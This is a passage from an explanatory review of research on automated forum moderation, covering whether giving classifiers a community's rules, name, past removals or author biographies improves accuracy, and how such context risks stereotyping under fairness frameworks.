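h_c is the row of numbers that represents the post, h_k represents the topic, W and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. h_k is the same for every post, so it shifts every post's score by the same amount before the conversion. The topics can affect two posts differently only in the last step, where the system averages the scores and gives more weight to topics that resemble the post. All ten forums share one set of topics, so the system can't apply different rules to different forums. The gains of 8 and 14 points are therefore weak evidence about the value of a forum's own rules.

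*Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Its model, ModQ, receives a comment and the forum's full list of rules and has to find the rule that applies, if any. One version marks the relevant passage in the list. The other, ModQ-Select, scores every rule against the comment and picks the best match. When training the first version, the team shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, even the correct one, so that the model couldn't just memorise which rule number people usually break.

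They trained and tested the models on NormVio and on 40,534 comments from 413 communities on Lemmy, a volunteer-run alternative to Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, so the team could recover the rules in force when a moderator removed each comment.

Giving a model the forum's rules only slightly improved its decisions about whether to keep or remove a comment. On Lemmy, Park and colleagues' model, which is given the forum's name but not its rules, scored 0.85 at recognising acceptable comments and 0.83 at recognising violations. ModQ-Select, which is given the rules, scored 0.87 and 0.86. On Reddit, the gains were larger for some rarer types of violation. The score for trolling rose from 0.72 to 0.80, and the score for doxxing (publishing someone's private details) rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

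The stronger argument for giving models a community's rules is that the benefit extends to communities and rules they weren't trained on. Samory and colleagues kept 20 communities and 20 rules out of the training data. All models did worse on these, but both versions of ModQ still outperformed the earlier systems in nearly every category. When ModQ-Select was wrong, it tended to label violations as acceptable, particularly where the rule was vague. Samory and colleagues recommend ModQ-Select as an aid to moderators, not a replacement, and note that moderators often disagree about such cases too.

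### Criteria that the rules leave out

Written rules are an incomplete guide to what moderators do. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tested models on 97 forums to compare the effect of giving them different kinds of information about the forum. They used removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected in 2016 and 2017, and added an equal number of comments that had stayed up.

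The table gives F1 and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen kept one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Venue context | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT | Forum's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | Forum's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BERT | None (trained on 60 forums together) | 0.73 | 0.80 |
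| BERT | Past removals (trained separately for each forum) | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The forum's name helped ChatGPT far more than it had helped Kurrek and colleagues' BERT. Kim and colleagues asked about removals for any reason, so knowing what the forum was for could help more. ChatGPT's training data probably also included a great deal about these forums, which were among Reddit's largest. The name of a small or new forum might not help it at all.

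ChatGPT did slightly worse when given a forum's rules than when given its name, and Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. About 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable. For more specific rules, it's often unclear from the wording how moderators apply them. The comparison isn't quite fair to the rules, though, because moderators don't delete everything that their rules prohibit, and the researchers asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete the comment when they gave it the name, but only whether the rules prohibited the comment when they gave it the rules.

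The rules clearly helped in some forums. ChatGPT's F1 rose from 0.32 with the forum's name to 0.48 with its rules in a fantasy football forum, and from 0.57 to 0.70 in a video game forum. Even so, BERT, a far smaller model, scored higher when trained on each forum's own removals, at 0.82 and 0.85.

To find out what the small models had learned, Kim and colleagues trained a variant that can score short phrases. During training, it splits each comment into two parts at random, scores each part separately, and adds the scores. This lets it estimate how strongly a phrase on its own points to removal in a given forum. In the fantasy football forum, "thinking about starting" had a high score. The forum bans separate threads about a member's own team, and people use that phrase when they ask for advice about theirs. In the video game forum, the names of certain games and companies had high scores,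 and many of the removed comments criticised those companies, which an outsider would not expect from the written rules.

Some of the learned criteria are too crude to use. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 neutral comments that mentioned a "mod", short for moderator. Of 60 forum-specific models, 16 predicted removal for all 50. Members often mention moderators to complain about them, and moderators often remove the complaints, so those models had learned to treat the word itself as a violation. Perspective made the same kind of error with the word "gay". A model that learns from past removals can replace a platform-wide bias with a forum-specific one.

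The advantage of training on each forum separately may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The BERT model without venue context was trained on 60 forums but tested on 97, so some of the test forums were missing from its training data. The removed comments came from ten months and the kept ones from only two, so a model could have learned to tell them apart by current events instead of the forum's standards.

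### The forum or the conversation?

A moderation model could receive a comment's forum, the conversation it belongs to, or both. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a benchmark of 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums on gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. The models had to predict which comments a forum would value. A comment counted as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the top 5% for its forum, and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70%.

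This task differs from moderation. Goyal and colleagues left out comments that moderators had removed, and an unpopular comment may break no rule. Upvotes also reflect the majority's taste. But the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a forum's standards, and they tested newer models than the other studies did.

The researchers tested each model with the comment alone, then added the forum's name and description, and finally added the parent comment, the one being replied to. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.58 with the comment alone, 0.61 with the name and description, and 0.62 with the parent comment. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that the researchers had trained on the forums' own votes, went from 0.65 to 0.66 and then 0.71. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, did worst, rising from 0.53 to 0.55.

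Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that the parent comment gives the most consistent benefit holds for Gemma but not for GPT-4o, which gained 0.03 from the forum's name and description and only 0.01 from the parent comment. Gemma had probably already learned about the forums from its training, so the description added little, whereas GPT-4o had no such training. No model received the parent comment without the forum's description, so the experiment can't show how much the parent comment would help by itself.

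For both models, the context mattered less than the training. Gemma did better with only the comment than GPT-4o did with all the context. A still smaller model, trained separately for each forum, reached 0.74. One reason is that forums reward different things. Friendly, supportive wording was the best predictor of a valued comment in the advice forums, but counted slightly against a comment in gaming and politics. With the simplest prompt, the large models rejected more than 80% of the comments that forums valued. The team found that GPT-4o often mistook short jokes for low effort and marked comments down for swearing that the forum accepted.

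### Which context to use, and for which messages

In these studies, the most useful context about a forum is its own record of moderation decisions, which is also the hardest to obtain. Even the smallest forum in Kim and colleagues' data supplied about 2,600 training examples, and the typical one nearly 18,000. A new forum has no such record. Its written rules are the best substitute, since ModQ performed better on unfamiliar communities than earlier systems did. This suits tools like Reddit's Rules Hub, which started with newly created forums. The forum's name alone is easy to supply and works well if the forum is already covered in the model's training data. Combining all three may help less than their separate gains suggest, because the information they provide overlaps.

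The benefit also depends on the message. Knowing the forum helps most with acceptable comments that look abusive, such as harmless uses of slurs, and with comments that break a local rule on topic or format. It helps much less with open insults. In Kurrek and colleagues' test, a model given the forum's name detected only 12 more of the 20,531 derogatory comments.

That pattern could be more valuable in practice than in these experiments, most of which used roughly equal numbers of violating and acceptable comments. In the English-language forums that Ye and colleagues followed, moderators removed fewer than 2% of comments. If 200 of a forum's 10,000 comments deserve removal, lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point would spare 98 acceptable comments, while raising the detection rate by one point would catch only 2 more violations. But nobody has yet shown that knowing the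 forum helps as much when violations are this rare.

Estimates of how many removals depend on local norms also vary widely. Park and colleagues found that 55% of the removed comments in NormVio broke rules on incivility or hate speech. But when Ye and colleagues ran models trained to detect offensive language on removed comments, the models classified only about 18% as offensive. NormVio contains only removals that moderators explained in public, which may not be typical of removals in general. If Ye and colleagues' figure is closer to the truth, most removals have little to do with offensive language, and knowing the forum could help more.

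All of this evidence comes from Reddit, except for a little from Lemmy, whose communities work in much the same way. A chat server or a news site's comment section may have no written rules of its own, or a much less distinct culture. The evidence is also almost entirely in English. Ye and colleagues collected comments from eight German, French and Spanish forums, but they gave their models no information about the forum or its rules, so the study doesn't show whether such information helps in those languages. The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025. A current model may have learned more about individual forums and may follow their rules more closely, but it may also gain less from being given information about the forum.

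## Does it help to know who the author is?

A forum's name and rules don't show whether a slur in the support forum came from a regular or from someone who joined that morning to insult people, but information about the author might. Researchers once reported large improvements from using this information, in one case more than ten points of F1. In the best recent test, though, more systems got worse than better when given the author's profile text.

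### Traits, past messages and networks

Mishra and colleagues group the older methods by how each one fills in the author's "profile", the row of numbers it uses alongside the message.

The simplest profiles contain hand-picked traits. In 2016, Waseem and Hovy tested whether knowing an author's gender helped classify tweets as racist, sexist or harmless, using a collection that many later researchers reused. They guessed gender from each author's name, and it made practically no difference. Unsvåg and Gambäck later gained about 3 points of F1 on the same tweets by adding each author's follower and friend counts and how active the account was. In the same paper, *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, they also tested datasets in other languages and found slight improvements that varied by dataset.

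A neural network can instead compute the profile from the author's past messages. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this for commenters on a Greek news site by giving them their own embeddings, which the model adjusted during training. Qian and colleagues used an author's recent tweets and similar tweets by other people.

A profile can also describe the author's social connections. Mishra and several co-authors built a graph of who followed whom among the people in Waseem and Hovy's collection. They used an algorithm called node2vec to turn the graph into profiles. Each profile is a list of numbers, and node2vec takes many random walks along the graph's links and gives similar lists to accounts that appear on the same walks. An account whose contacts post sexist jokes therefore gets a profile like theirs, whatever it has posted itself.

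| Author context | Messages | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 73.89 | F1 73.93 |
| Embedding for each commenter | Greek news comments | AUROC 79.24 | AUROC 80.71 |
| Recent tweets | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 70.3 | F1 77.4 |
| Follower network | The racist tweets among them | F1 72.28 | F1 75.09 |
| Follower network | The sexist tweets among them | F1 72.09 | F1 82.75 |

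When the team added the tweets themselves to the graph in 2019, F1 rose further, to 79.49 for racism and 84.44 for sexism. Mishra and colleagues conclude that profiles help more when they contain more context. They credit homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. (All three reviewers were also authors of the two follower-network studies.)

Networks helped on other data too. On a different collection of tweets, a graph of who retweeted whom added 5 points. On a French gaming site, a classifier that used only the pattern of who talked to whom reached an F1 of 89, compared with 81 for one that used the text.

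### When a model learns names instead of abuse

Most of the figures in the table come from Waseem and Hovy's collection of tweets, and very few people wrote the abusive ones. According to *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), the collection has 1,858 authors, but one wrote 1,927 of the racist tweets, and two others wrote 1,320 and 964 of the sexist ones. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports that the most prolific author in each category wrote 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones.

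This matters because researchers usually split a collection at random into training and test messages. Here, nearly every racist tweet in the test data comes from an author whose other racist tweets are in the training data. An author's profile is the same row of numbers each time, so a model can use it to identify the author. A model could flag every tweet with one of those authors' profiles and catch about 96% of the racist tweets without using their words, but this would not help it detect racist tweets from new accounts.

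Mishra and colleagues call this comment distribution bias. They also describe label distribution bias, which occurs when a dataset includes only a person's abusive messages. A model trained on that dataset can learn to treat everything the person writes as abuse, because it has none of their ordinary posts to learn from. If the abusers in the sample also follow each other, a network profile will look more useful than it is.

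*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that scores on popular datasets are much lower in realistic settings that reduce such biases. The problem is worst when researchers collect messages by searching for particular topics or words, and when much of the abuse is implicit. It also extends beyond author profiles. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete) contrasts the nearly perfect results in publications with the platforms' limited success. *HateDay* (2024) tested models on a random sample of real posts and found that academic datasets had largely overestimated their performance.

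It's hard to say how much of the ten-point gain on sexism would remain in a fairer test. The concentration of tweets among a few authors can't be the whole explanation, because almost all the racist tweets came from one person, yet adding the follower network raised the score on racism by less than 3 points. A text-only model can also learn a prolific author's favourite phrases, so the scores in both columns of the table are probably too high, and the difference between them could be too high or too low.

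*You Are What You Tweet* defends author profiles against the bad experiments. A benchmark contains an arbitrary selection of a person's tweets, but a platform has the account's whole history. If an account has posted racist abuse a hundred times, a moderator would reasonably want to know that before judging its next ambiguous post. That is a fair point about repeat offenders, but to show that profiles also help with everyone else, researchers would have to test a model on people whose posts were not in its training data.

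### The same posts with and without biographies

MultiPRIDE, a shared task held in early 2026, comes closer to a fair test. In a shared task, organisers release labelled training data and teams compete to predict the hidden labels of test messages. MultiPRIDE was part of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues describe its design and results in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*.

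The teams had to decide whether a post used an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. In Task A, their systems received only the post. In Task B, the systems could also use the author's Twitter bio.

The organisers assembled 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022: 1,811 in Italian, 1,711 in English and 1,461 in Spanish. They searched for slurs and identity words, and then for posts that also contained words like "pride" or "rainbow". Only the Italian and Spanish posts came with biographies. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority view became the label. The share of reclaimed uses was 19% in Italian, 15% in Spanish and 9% in English.

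The "not reclaimed" label covered neutral and supportive posts as well as abusive ones. The results therefore show how well systems recognise reclaimed language, which is only one part of a moderation decision.

Nineteen teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested the systems on the rest. The score was F1, averaged over the two labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each team could submit up to two runs, or sets of predictions, for each task and language. Ferrando and colleagues compared the runs that had a counterpart in both tasks, including two from their own baseline, a BERT model for each language.

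| Language | Pairs of runs | Better with biographies | Worse with biographies | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0.034 | 0.113 |
| Spanish | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.029 | 0.155 |

The median change was a loss of less than 0.01, so a typical system did about as well with biographies as without them. Eight runs lost more than 0.03, and only two gained that much.

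The best scores were similar with and without biographies. In Italian, they were 0.898 from the text alone and 0.902 with biographies. In Spanish, they were 0.778 and 0.738.

The largest gain and the largest loss both came from systems that weren't working well. The largest gain was in an Italian run, whose score rose from 0.831 to 0.864, but the same team's simpler system had already scored 0.896 without biographies. The largest loss was in Spanish, where the NetGuardAI team's score fell from 0.648 to 0.493. Its model found 64 of the 88 reclaimed uses from the text alone but only 3 with biographies, because it had almost stopped using the "reclaimed" label. That looks more like a training failure than a fair measure of what biographies are worth. Even without NetGuardAI's two pairs, 13 runs got worse with biographies and 9 got better.

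The pairs aren't perfect comparisons either, because some teams changed more than the input between the two tasks. Two of the cleaner comparisons gave opposite results in Italian. The organisers' baseline used the same type of model in both tasks and gained 0.025 in Italian but lost 0.003 in Spanish. The SaFe Tweets team used the same system for both tasks and lost 0.073 in Italian.

### What the teams thought went wrong

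Most of the teams that offered an explanation blamed noise. Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică, in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE*, found that many Spanish biographies contained generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". Such text gives a classifier more words to consider but no more examples for learning which words matter. They suggest a model that ignores the generic parts of a biography and uses only the parts about identity.

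Visconti and Manzi reached a similar conclusion in *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE*. When they attached the biography to the tweet and changed nothing else, their system found 75 of the 139 reclaimed uses in the Italian test data, down from 103. The added text seems to have diluted the signs of reclaimed use in the tweets.

The best system in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza) was a logistic regression on words and fragments of words. On 218 tweets the team set aside for testing, it recognised 40 of 42 reclaimed uses from the text alone, but only 31 when it was also given users' biographies. The biographies often contained hashtags, quotations and political statements unrelated to reclaimed language. Yet when the team repeatedly split the rest of its training data for testing, adding biographies raised the average score slightly, from 0.885 to 0.904. With so few reclaimed examples,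 the result can depend on which tweets end up in the test.

The Kenji-Endo team trained a small language model from scratch on text without emojis. About 34% of the biographies contained a symbol that the model's vocabulary didn't cover, compared with 10% of the tweets. Some people signal that they are LGBTQ with a pride flag, so the model may miss the clearest clue in a biography.

Ciminelli, Corvino and colleagues disagree that biographies are unhelpful. In *The Hate Busters at MultiPRIDE*, they argue that biographies help a lot in distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses, especially in Italian, where their better system's score rose from 0.850 to 0.883. In Spanish, however, the score for the same type of system fell from 0.778 to 0.719.

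The data point to another explanation: the wording alone often showed whether a term was reclaimed. In the Italian test data, 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were not reclaimed, while a playful respelling of an Italian slur for gay men appeared only in reclaimed posts. A system that had learned those two patterns could gain little more from a user's biography. The organisers acknowledge that they may have made such clues more common by searching for words about pride.

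That explanation works better for Italian than for Spanish, where scores had much more room to improve and biographies still didn't help. In English, the wording revealed the least and the best score was only 0.642, but there were no biographies to test.

### A system that guesses who is LGBTQ

A biography might be more useful if a system first worked out what it implied about the author. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) built a system on the assumption that LGBTQ people are more likely than others to use these slurs in a reclaimed way.

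Tedeschini and Fasulo first gave each tweet and its author's biography to DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, and prompted it to judge whether the user belonged to the LGBT community, based on the writing style, the content and anything else relevant. It classified the user as a member in 40% of the Italian examples and 41% of the Spanish ones, more than twice the share of reclaimed uses. They treat these classifications as rough signs of affiliation rather than facts, and they acknowledge the risks to privacy, which a later section discusses.

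They then trained an encoder, a model that converts text into a row of numbers, to reproduce DeepSeek's guesses. It matched them 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, compared with about 60% for always answering "no". Nobody checked the guesses against what the authors would have said about themselves.

Finally, they combined this author encoder with a second encoder trained to recognise reclaimed uses. Both received the tweet and the biography, because an author encoder that received only the biography had done worse in early experiments. A learned "gate" decides how much each one counts:

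g = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁[h_text; h_user]))

h = g ⊙ h_text + (1 − g) ⊙ h_user

Here h_text and h_user are the two encoders' rows of numbers, placed end to end inside the square brackets. W₁ and W₂ are learned, σ keeps every entry of g between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The result h depends mostly on the encoder trained to recognise reclaimed uses where g is close to 1, and mostly on the author encoder where g is close to 0. The system computes g separately for each tweet, so it can in principle rely on the author only when the wording is unclear.

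Adding the author encoder didn't help. Tedeschini and Fasulo compared their system with an ordinary BERT-like model that received the same tweets and biographies, and trained each five times. The ordinary model averaged 0.90 in Italian and 0.67 in Spanish, against 0.88 and 0.64 for their system, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the official test, their system scored 0.855 in Italian, clearly below the organisers' baseline with biographies (0.898), and 0.695 in Spanish, about the same as the baseline (0.697).

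Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek based its guesses about the authors only on the same tweets and biographies that the ordinary model had. The guesses could add DeepSeek's general knowledge of how people describe themselves, but they also added its mistakes.

Across the five training runs, the ordinary model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03, although only the random starting point changed. That is about as large as the biggest gain any MultiPRIDE team got from biographies. Scores vary more on a small set of tweets like the one Tedeschini and Fasulo used, but many of the smaller gains and losses in the competition could still be due to chance.

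Some of the system's errors were more worrying than its average score. It classified several openly hostile Italian tweets as reclaimed, including one whose author hoped the coronavirus would clear out a political party's supporters and called them slurs for gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo couldn't establish the cause, but they suspect that the author encoder may sometimes have outweighed plain hostility in the text. If so, a moderation system built this way could allow abuse from people who seem to belong to the group the slurs target.

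### Would better information about authors help?

Tedeschini and Fasulo take their result as a sign that the design is workable, and hope that richer information, such as images or an author's social network, will make it useful. Richer information could help because biographies are a poor source. Between 6% and 8% of the Italian and Spanish training examples had no biography, and many others had one that said nothing about identity. In one Spanish example, a cheerful reclaimed tweet about waking up gayer than ever, the biography gave only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia, so no method could have learned from it that the author was gay.

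An author's earlier posts could be more informative. If the man who wrote about the meet-up has used the f-slur affectionately for years, and his friends have answered in the same way, that is better evidence than a line about his job. Contextual information brought major improvements in an earlier EVALITA competition on the stance people take in Italian tweets, which is partly why Ferrando and colleagues expected biographies to help.

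But better information about identity wouldn't settle every case. Visconti and Manzi describe an Italian tweet whose author says he is proud to be gay and doesn't mind the word "gay", but takes offence when people call him any of the slurs he lists. Their text-only system wrongly classified the tweet as reclaiming those slurs, apparently because of the words about pride. Confirming that he was gay would have further supported the wrong classification.

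Language models don't always make good use of information about the author. When Chance and Chang told models to assume that an author belonged to the group, some improved and others got worse. In the MultiPRIDE competition, the Avahi team used Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model. Adding biographies raised its score by 0.013 in Italian and lowered it by 0.011 in Spanish. Most other teams used much smaller models, so the competition doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a biography or a long posting history.

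It also doesn't show whether author context helps a model that is already given the forum, because the systems it tested weren't given that information. Knowing that a post comes from the support forum already makes a friendly reading of the f-slur likely. Information about the author would matter mainly when a visitor comes there to insult people, or when a gay man uses the word somewhere less welcoming. To find out whether it helps in those cases, researchers would need posts that are ambiguous from their wording alone, authors who have stated their own identity, and a test set that includes nobody from the training data.

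## When does community context become stereotyping?

A model that uses a forum's name or an author's contacts judges a message partly by what other people have posted. The model can become more accurate overall as a result and still treat some authors badly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how this happens.

### One sentence in two forums

The formula is simplest in terms of odds. If 80% of a set of messages are abusive, the odds of abuse are 80 to 20, or 4. If 20% are abusive, the odds are 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

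posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how often messages of this kind are abusive in the forum. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone who meant abuse would write these words, divided by the probability that someone who meant no abuse would write them. The posterior odds combine the two.

Suppose that someone jeering at the group and someone celebrating with them are equally likely to write the sentence about the meet-up, "So proud of all you f-slurs for turning up last night". The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the wording is not evidence for either reading. Suppose also that each forum has 1,000 such ambiguous sentences, that 20% of them are abusive in the support forum and 80% in the mocking forum, and that the model flags any message whose probability of abuse is above 50%.

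In the support forum, the posterior odds of abuse are 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, a probability of 20%, so the model lets all of these sentences through. In the mocking forum, the odds are 4 × 1 = 4, a probability of 80%, so it flags them all. A text-only model can't tell the forums apart, so it has to treat all 2,000 sentences alike, even though half are abusive.

| Model | Acceptable sentences flagged | Abusive sentences let through | Accuracy |
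|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, flags them all | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Text-only, flags none | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Knows the forum | 200, all in the mocking forum | 200, all in the support forum | 80% |

Knowing the forum removes 600 of the 1,000 errors, but the other 400 all involve people who aren't typical of the forum they post in. One of the 200 false positives might come from a gay man who finds the photograph of the meet-up in the mocking forum and responds to the jeers by congratulating his friends in the same words. The 200 false negatives come from people who join the support forum to insult its members.

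The man who answers back can avoid being flagged by wording his reply more clearly, but it has to be much clearer than it would need to be elsewhere. In the mocking forum, the posterior odds of abuse fall below 1 only if the likelihood ratio is below 1/4, so the text must be more than four times as likely under the acceptable reading as under the abusive one. If it is only three times as likely, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, or a 57% probability of abuse, and the model still flags it. In the support forum, the same calculation benefits abusers. A sentence that is three times as likely under the abusive reading has posterior odds of only 0.75, or a 43% probability of abuse, and stays up.

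The threshold also matters. A 90% threshold requires posterior odds above 9, and the mocking forum's prior odds of 4 are too low unless the text itself points to abuse. The man's sentence then stays up, but so do the 800 jeers that use the same words, and accuracy on these sentences drops back to 50%.

Real models don't calculate these odds explicitly, and they can learn that a word means different things in different forums, which changes the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. But a model that uses the forum at all will tend to make errors of this kind. They may account for some of the 1,067 decisions that Kurrek and colleagues' model got right without the forum's name and wrong with it.

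### Fair evidence or guilt by association?

Economists call a closely related practice statistical discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines it as using a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to pursue a goal that isn't itself prejudiced. A car insurer does this when it charges men more because they have more accidents. In taste-based discrimination, by contrast, the decision-maker gives up some benefit to avoid dealing with a group. Forum membership isn't a protected attribute, but it can be a close proxy for one, as it is in a support forum for gay men.

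The case for using such evidence is that ignoring it can hurt the people the decision-maker hopes to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from criminal justice. A woman is usually less likely to be violent in future than a man with a similar record, so a risk score that ignores gender exaggerates the danger from women. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men. A text-only model can make the same kind of mistake about the support forum. If it flags the ambiguous sentences, 800 of its false positives are friendly messages from that forum, and identifying the forum would have prevented all of them.

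The case against using community context starts from redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated, meaning that 10% of applicants with a 10% score default, whatever their group. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy members of a minority who live in high-risk areas. The mocking forum's score of 80% is calibrated in the same way, since 80% of the sentences that receive it are abusive. But calibration doesn't help the man who answered back, because his message gets the same score as the jeers around it.

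The bank's conduct is so hard to defend because it had better evidence and did not use it. A moderation system is open to the same complaint if it could have read the thread but did not. Suppose the man was replying to a post that insulted him, and that harmless messages are eight times as likely as abusive ones to be replies of this kind. With this added context, the posterior odds that his message is abusive fall from 4 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, and it stays up in the mocking forum.

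Adding context can also count the same fact twice. If the system finds several regulars of the mocking forum among an author's contacts, it might multiply the odds of abuse by four again, raising them to 16 to 1, or a 94% probability. But people who post in a forum tend to have contacts there, so the contacts may add little new information. A researcher who studies the forum would have the same fact counted against them twice.

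It also matters whether the model uses the forum to interpret the words or to judge the person who wrote them. It isn't unfair to anyone for a model to learn that Honda owners use an apparent slur to mean "transmission". But in the mocking forum, the model flags the man's sentence because of the sort of person who usually posts there. The distinction isn't always clear, since the f-slur sounds affectionate in the support forum partly because most of the people who use it there are gay. Still, using a forum's name to understand a message looks most like using ordinary evidence, while using it to judge a message the model hasn't understood looks most like stereotyping.

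Even the 80% figure may be wrong, because past removals are an imperfect record of abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term label bias for records that misstate what they are supposed to measure. For example, if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offence, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk from Black people. In the worked example, the model also flags all of the ambiguous sentences in the mocking forum, although only 80% are abusive. If an operator used those decisions as labels to train the next model, that model would learn that such sentences are always abusive there and never abusive in the support forum.

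### Blindness, awareness and the trouble with both

One response is to forbid the use of groups altogether. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this anti-classification. It requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute:

d(x) = d(x′) whenever x_u = x′_u

Here, d is the decision, x and x′ describe the two people, and x_u is everything in the description except the protected attributes. A text-only model meets this condition automatically, but it can treat groups unequally, as the classifiers that over-flagged African American English did.

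Engineers have tried a compromise in which a model uses group membership during training to learn a rule that treats groups more equally, but doesn't receive it when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, demonstrated a problem with this using invented data in which employers had hired purely on work experience. Women in the data had less experience on average and longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates of women and men by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, because their hair was short.

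Lipton and colleagues then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme. The programme had admitted women and men at almost equal rates, so the team created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The method partly corrected this bias, but it also changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. Country of origin and field of interest predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but that was enough for the method to favour applicants who resembled a typical woman.

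*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) also objects that a method like this could discourage women from entering the fields where they are rare. The method helps applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantages those in fields with more men, such as machine learning.

Suppose a platform trained a text-only moderation model to flag gay and straight authors at equal rates. The model could do so by flagging messages with rainbow emojis or drag slang less often. This would benefit a straight visitor who had picked up the slang, but not a gay man who uses neither.

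If the other data completely reveal which group a person belongs to, withholding that label from a model does not restrict its decisions. Lipton and colleagues show that when a protected attribute z can be calculated from the rest of the data as g(x), any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without using z. A platform's promise not to use sexual orientation restricts its model very little if the model can see which support forums people post in.

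Lipton and colleagues prefer to use group membership openly and set a separate threshold for each group. This preserves the ranking within a group, so a less qualified woman is never chosen over a better-qualified one because of her hair. In the admissions data, separate thresholds matched the compromise method's accuracy with a slightly smaller gap between women and men, and nearly closed the gap when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one further percentage point. But this approach requires knowing each person's group. Separate thresholds for forums are easy because an operator always knows where a message was posted, but separate thresholds for gay and straight authors would depend on guesses, and guesses of that kind did not help in the MultiPRIDE competition.

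Corbett-Davies and Goel favour a single threshold with the most accurate risk estimate available, even if the estimate uses protected attributes. On this view, two messages with the same probability of abuse deserve the same decision wherever they appear. Error rates may then differ between groups, which they argue is a normal consequence of the groups having different levels of risk. In the worked example, the model flags every acceptable ambiguous sentence in the mocking forum and none in the support forum.

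The same conflict arose in a well-known dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial score used to predict reoffending, had unequal error rates for different racial groups, and the news organisation ProPublica accused its maker, Northpointe, of discrimination. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) recounts that later work proved a score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration is compatible with equalising just one kind of error, and that any method of doing so works no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. A calibrated moderation model that equalised one kind of error across forums would therefore do no better than one that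 randomised its predictions for some authors' messages.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, take a different starting point, the comparison between individuals. They show that equal treatment of groups on average can coexist with blatant unfairness to particular people. Their own rule is that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, which they write as:

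D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for individual x. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different individuals x and y are for the task at hand, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. The "awareness" in the title means knowing d.

In moderation, the rule limits how much the forum may affect removal. If identical sentences in the two forums count as fully alike, d is 0 and the model must give them the same probability of removal. If the difference in forum makes d 0.3, the probabilities may differ by at most 30 percentage points, for example 65% in the mocking forum and 35% in the support forum. Accuracy on the ambiguous sentences would then be 59%, compared with 80% when removal depends only on the forum. The rule would also allow one of two identical sentences in the same forum to be removed and the other kept by chance,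 which moderators would find hard to explain.

The rule doesn't specify the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that finding it is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. The operator of a moderation system would then have to state publicly how much a forum's reputation may count against a message. An operator could meet a requirement for blindness or accuracy alone without disclosing this.

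### Five considerations for using author and network information

Mishra and colleagues set out five considerations for abuse detection systems that use information about authors and their networks.

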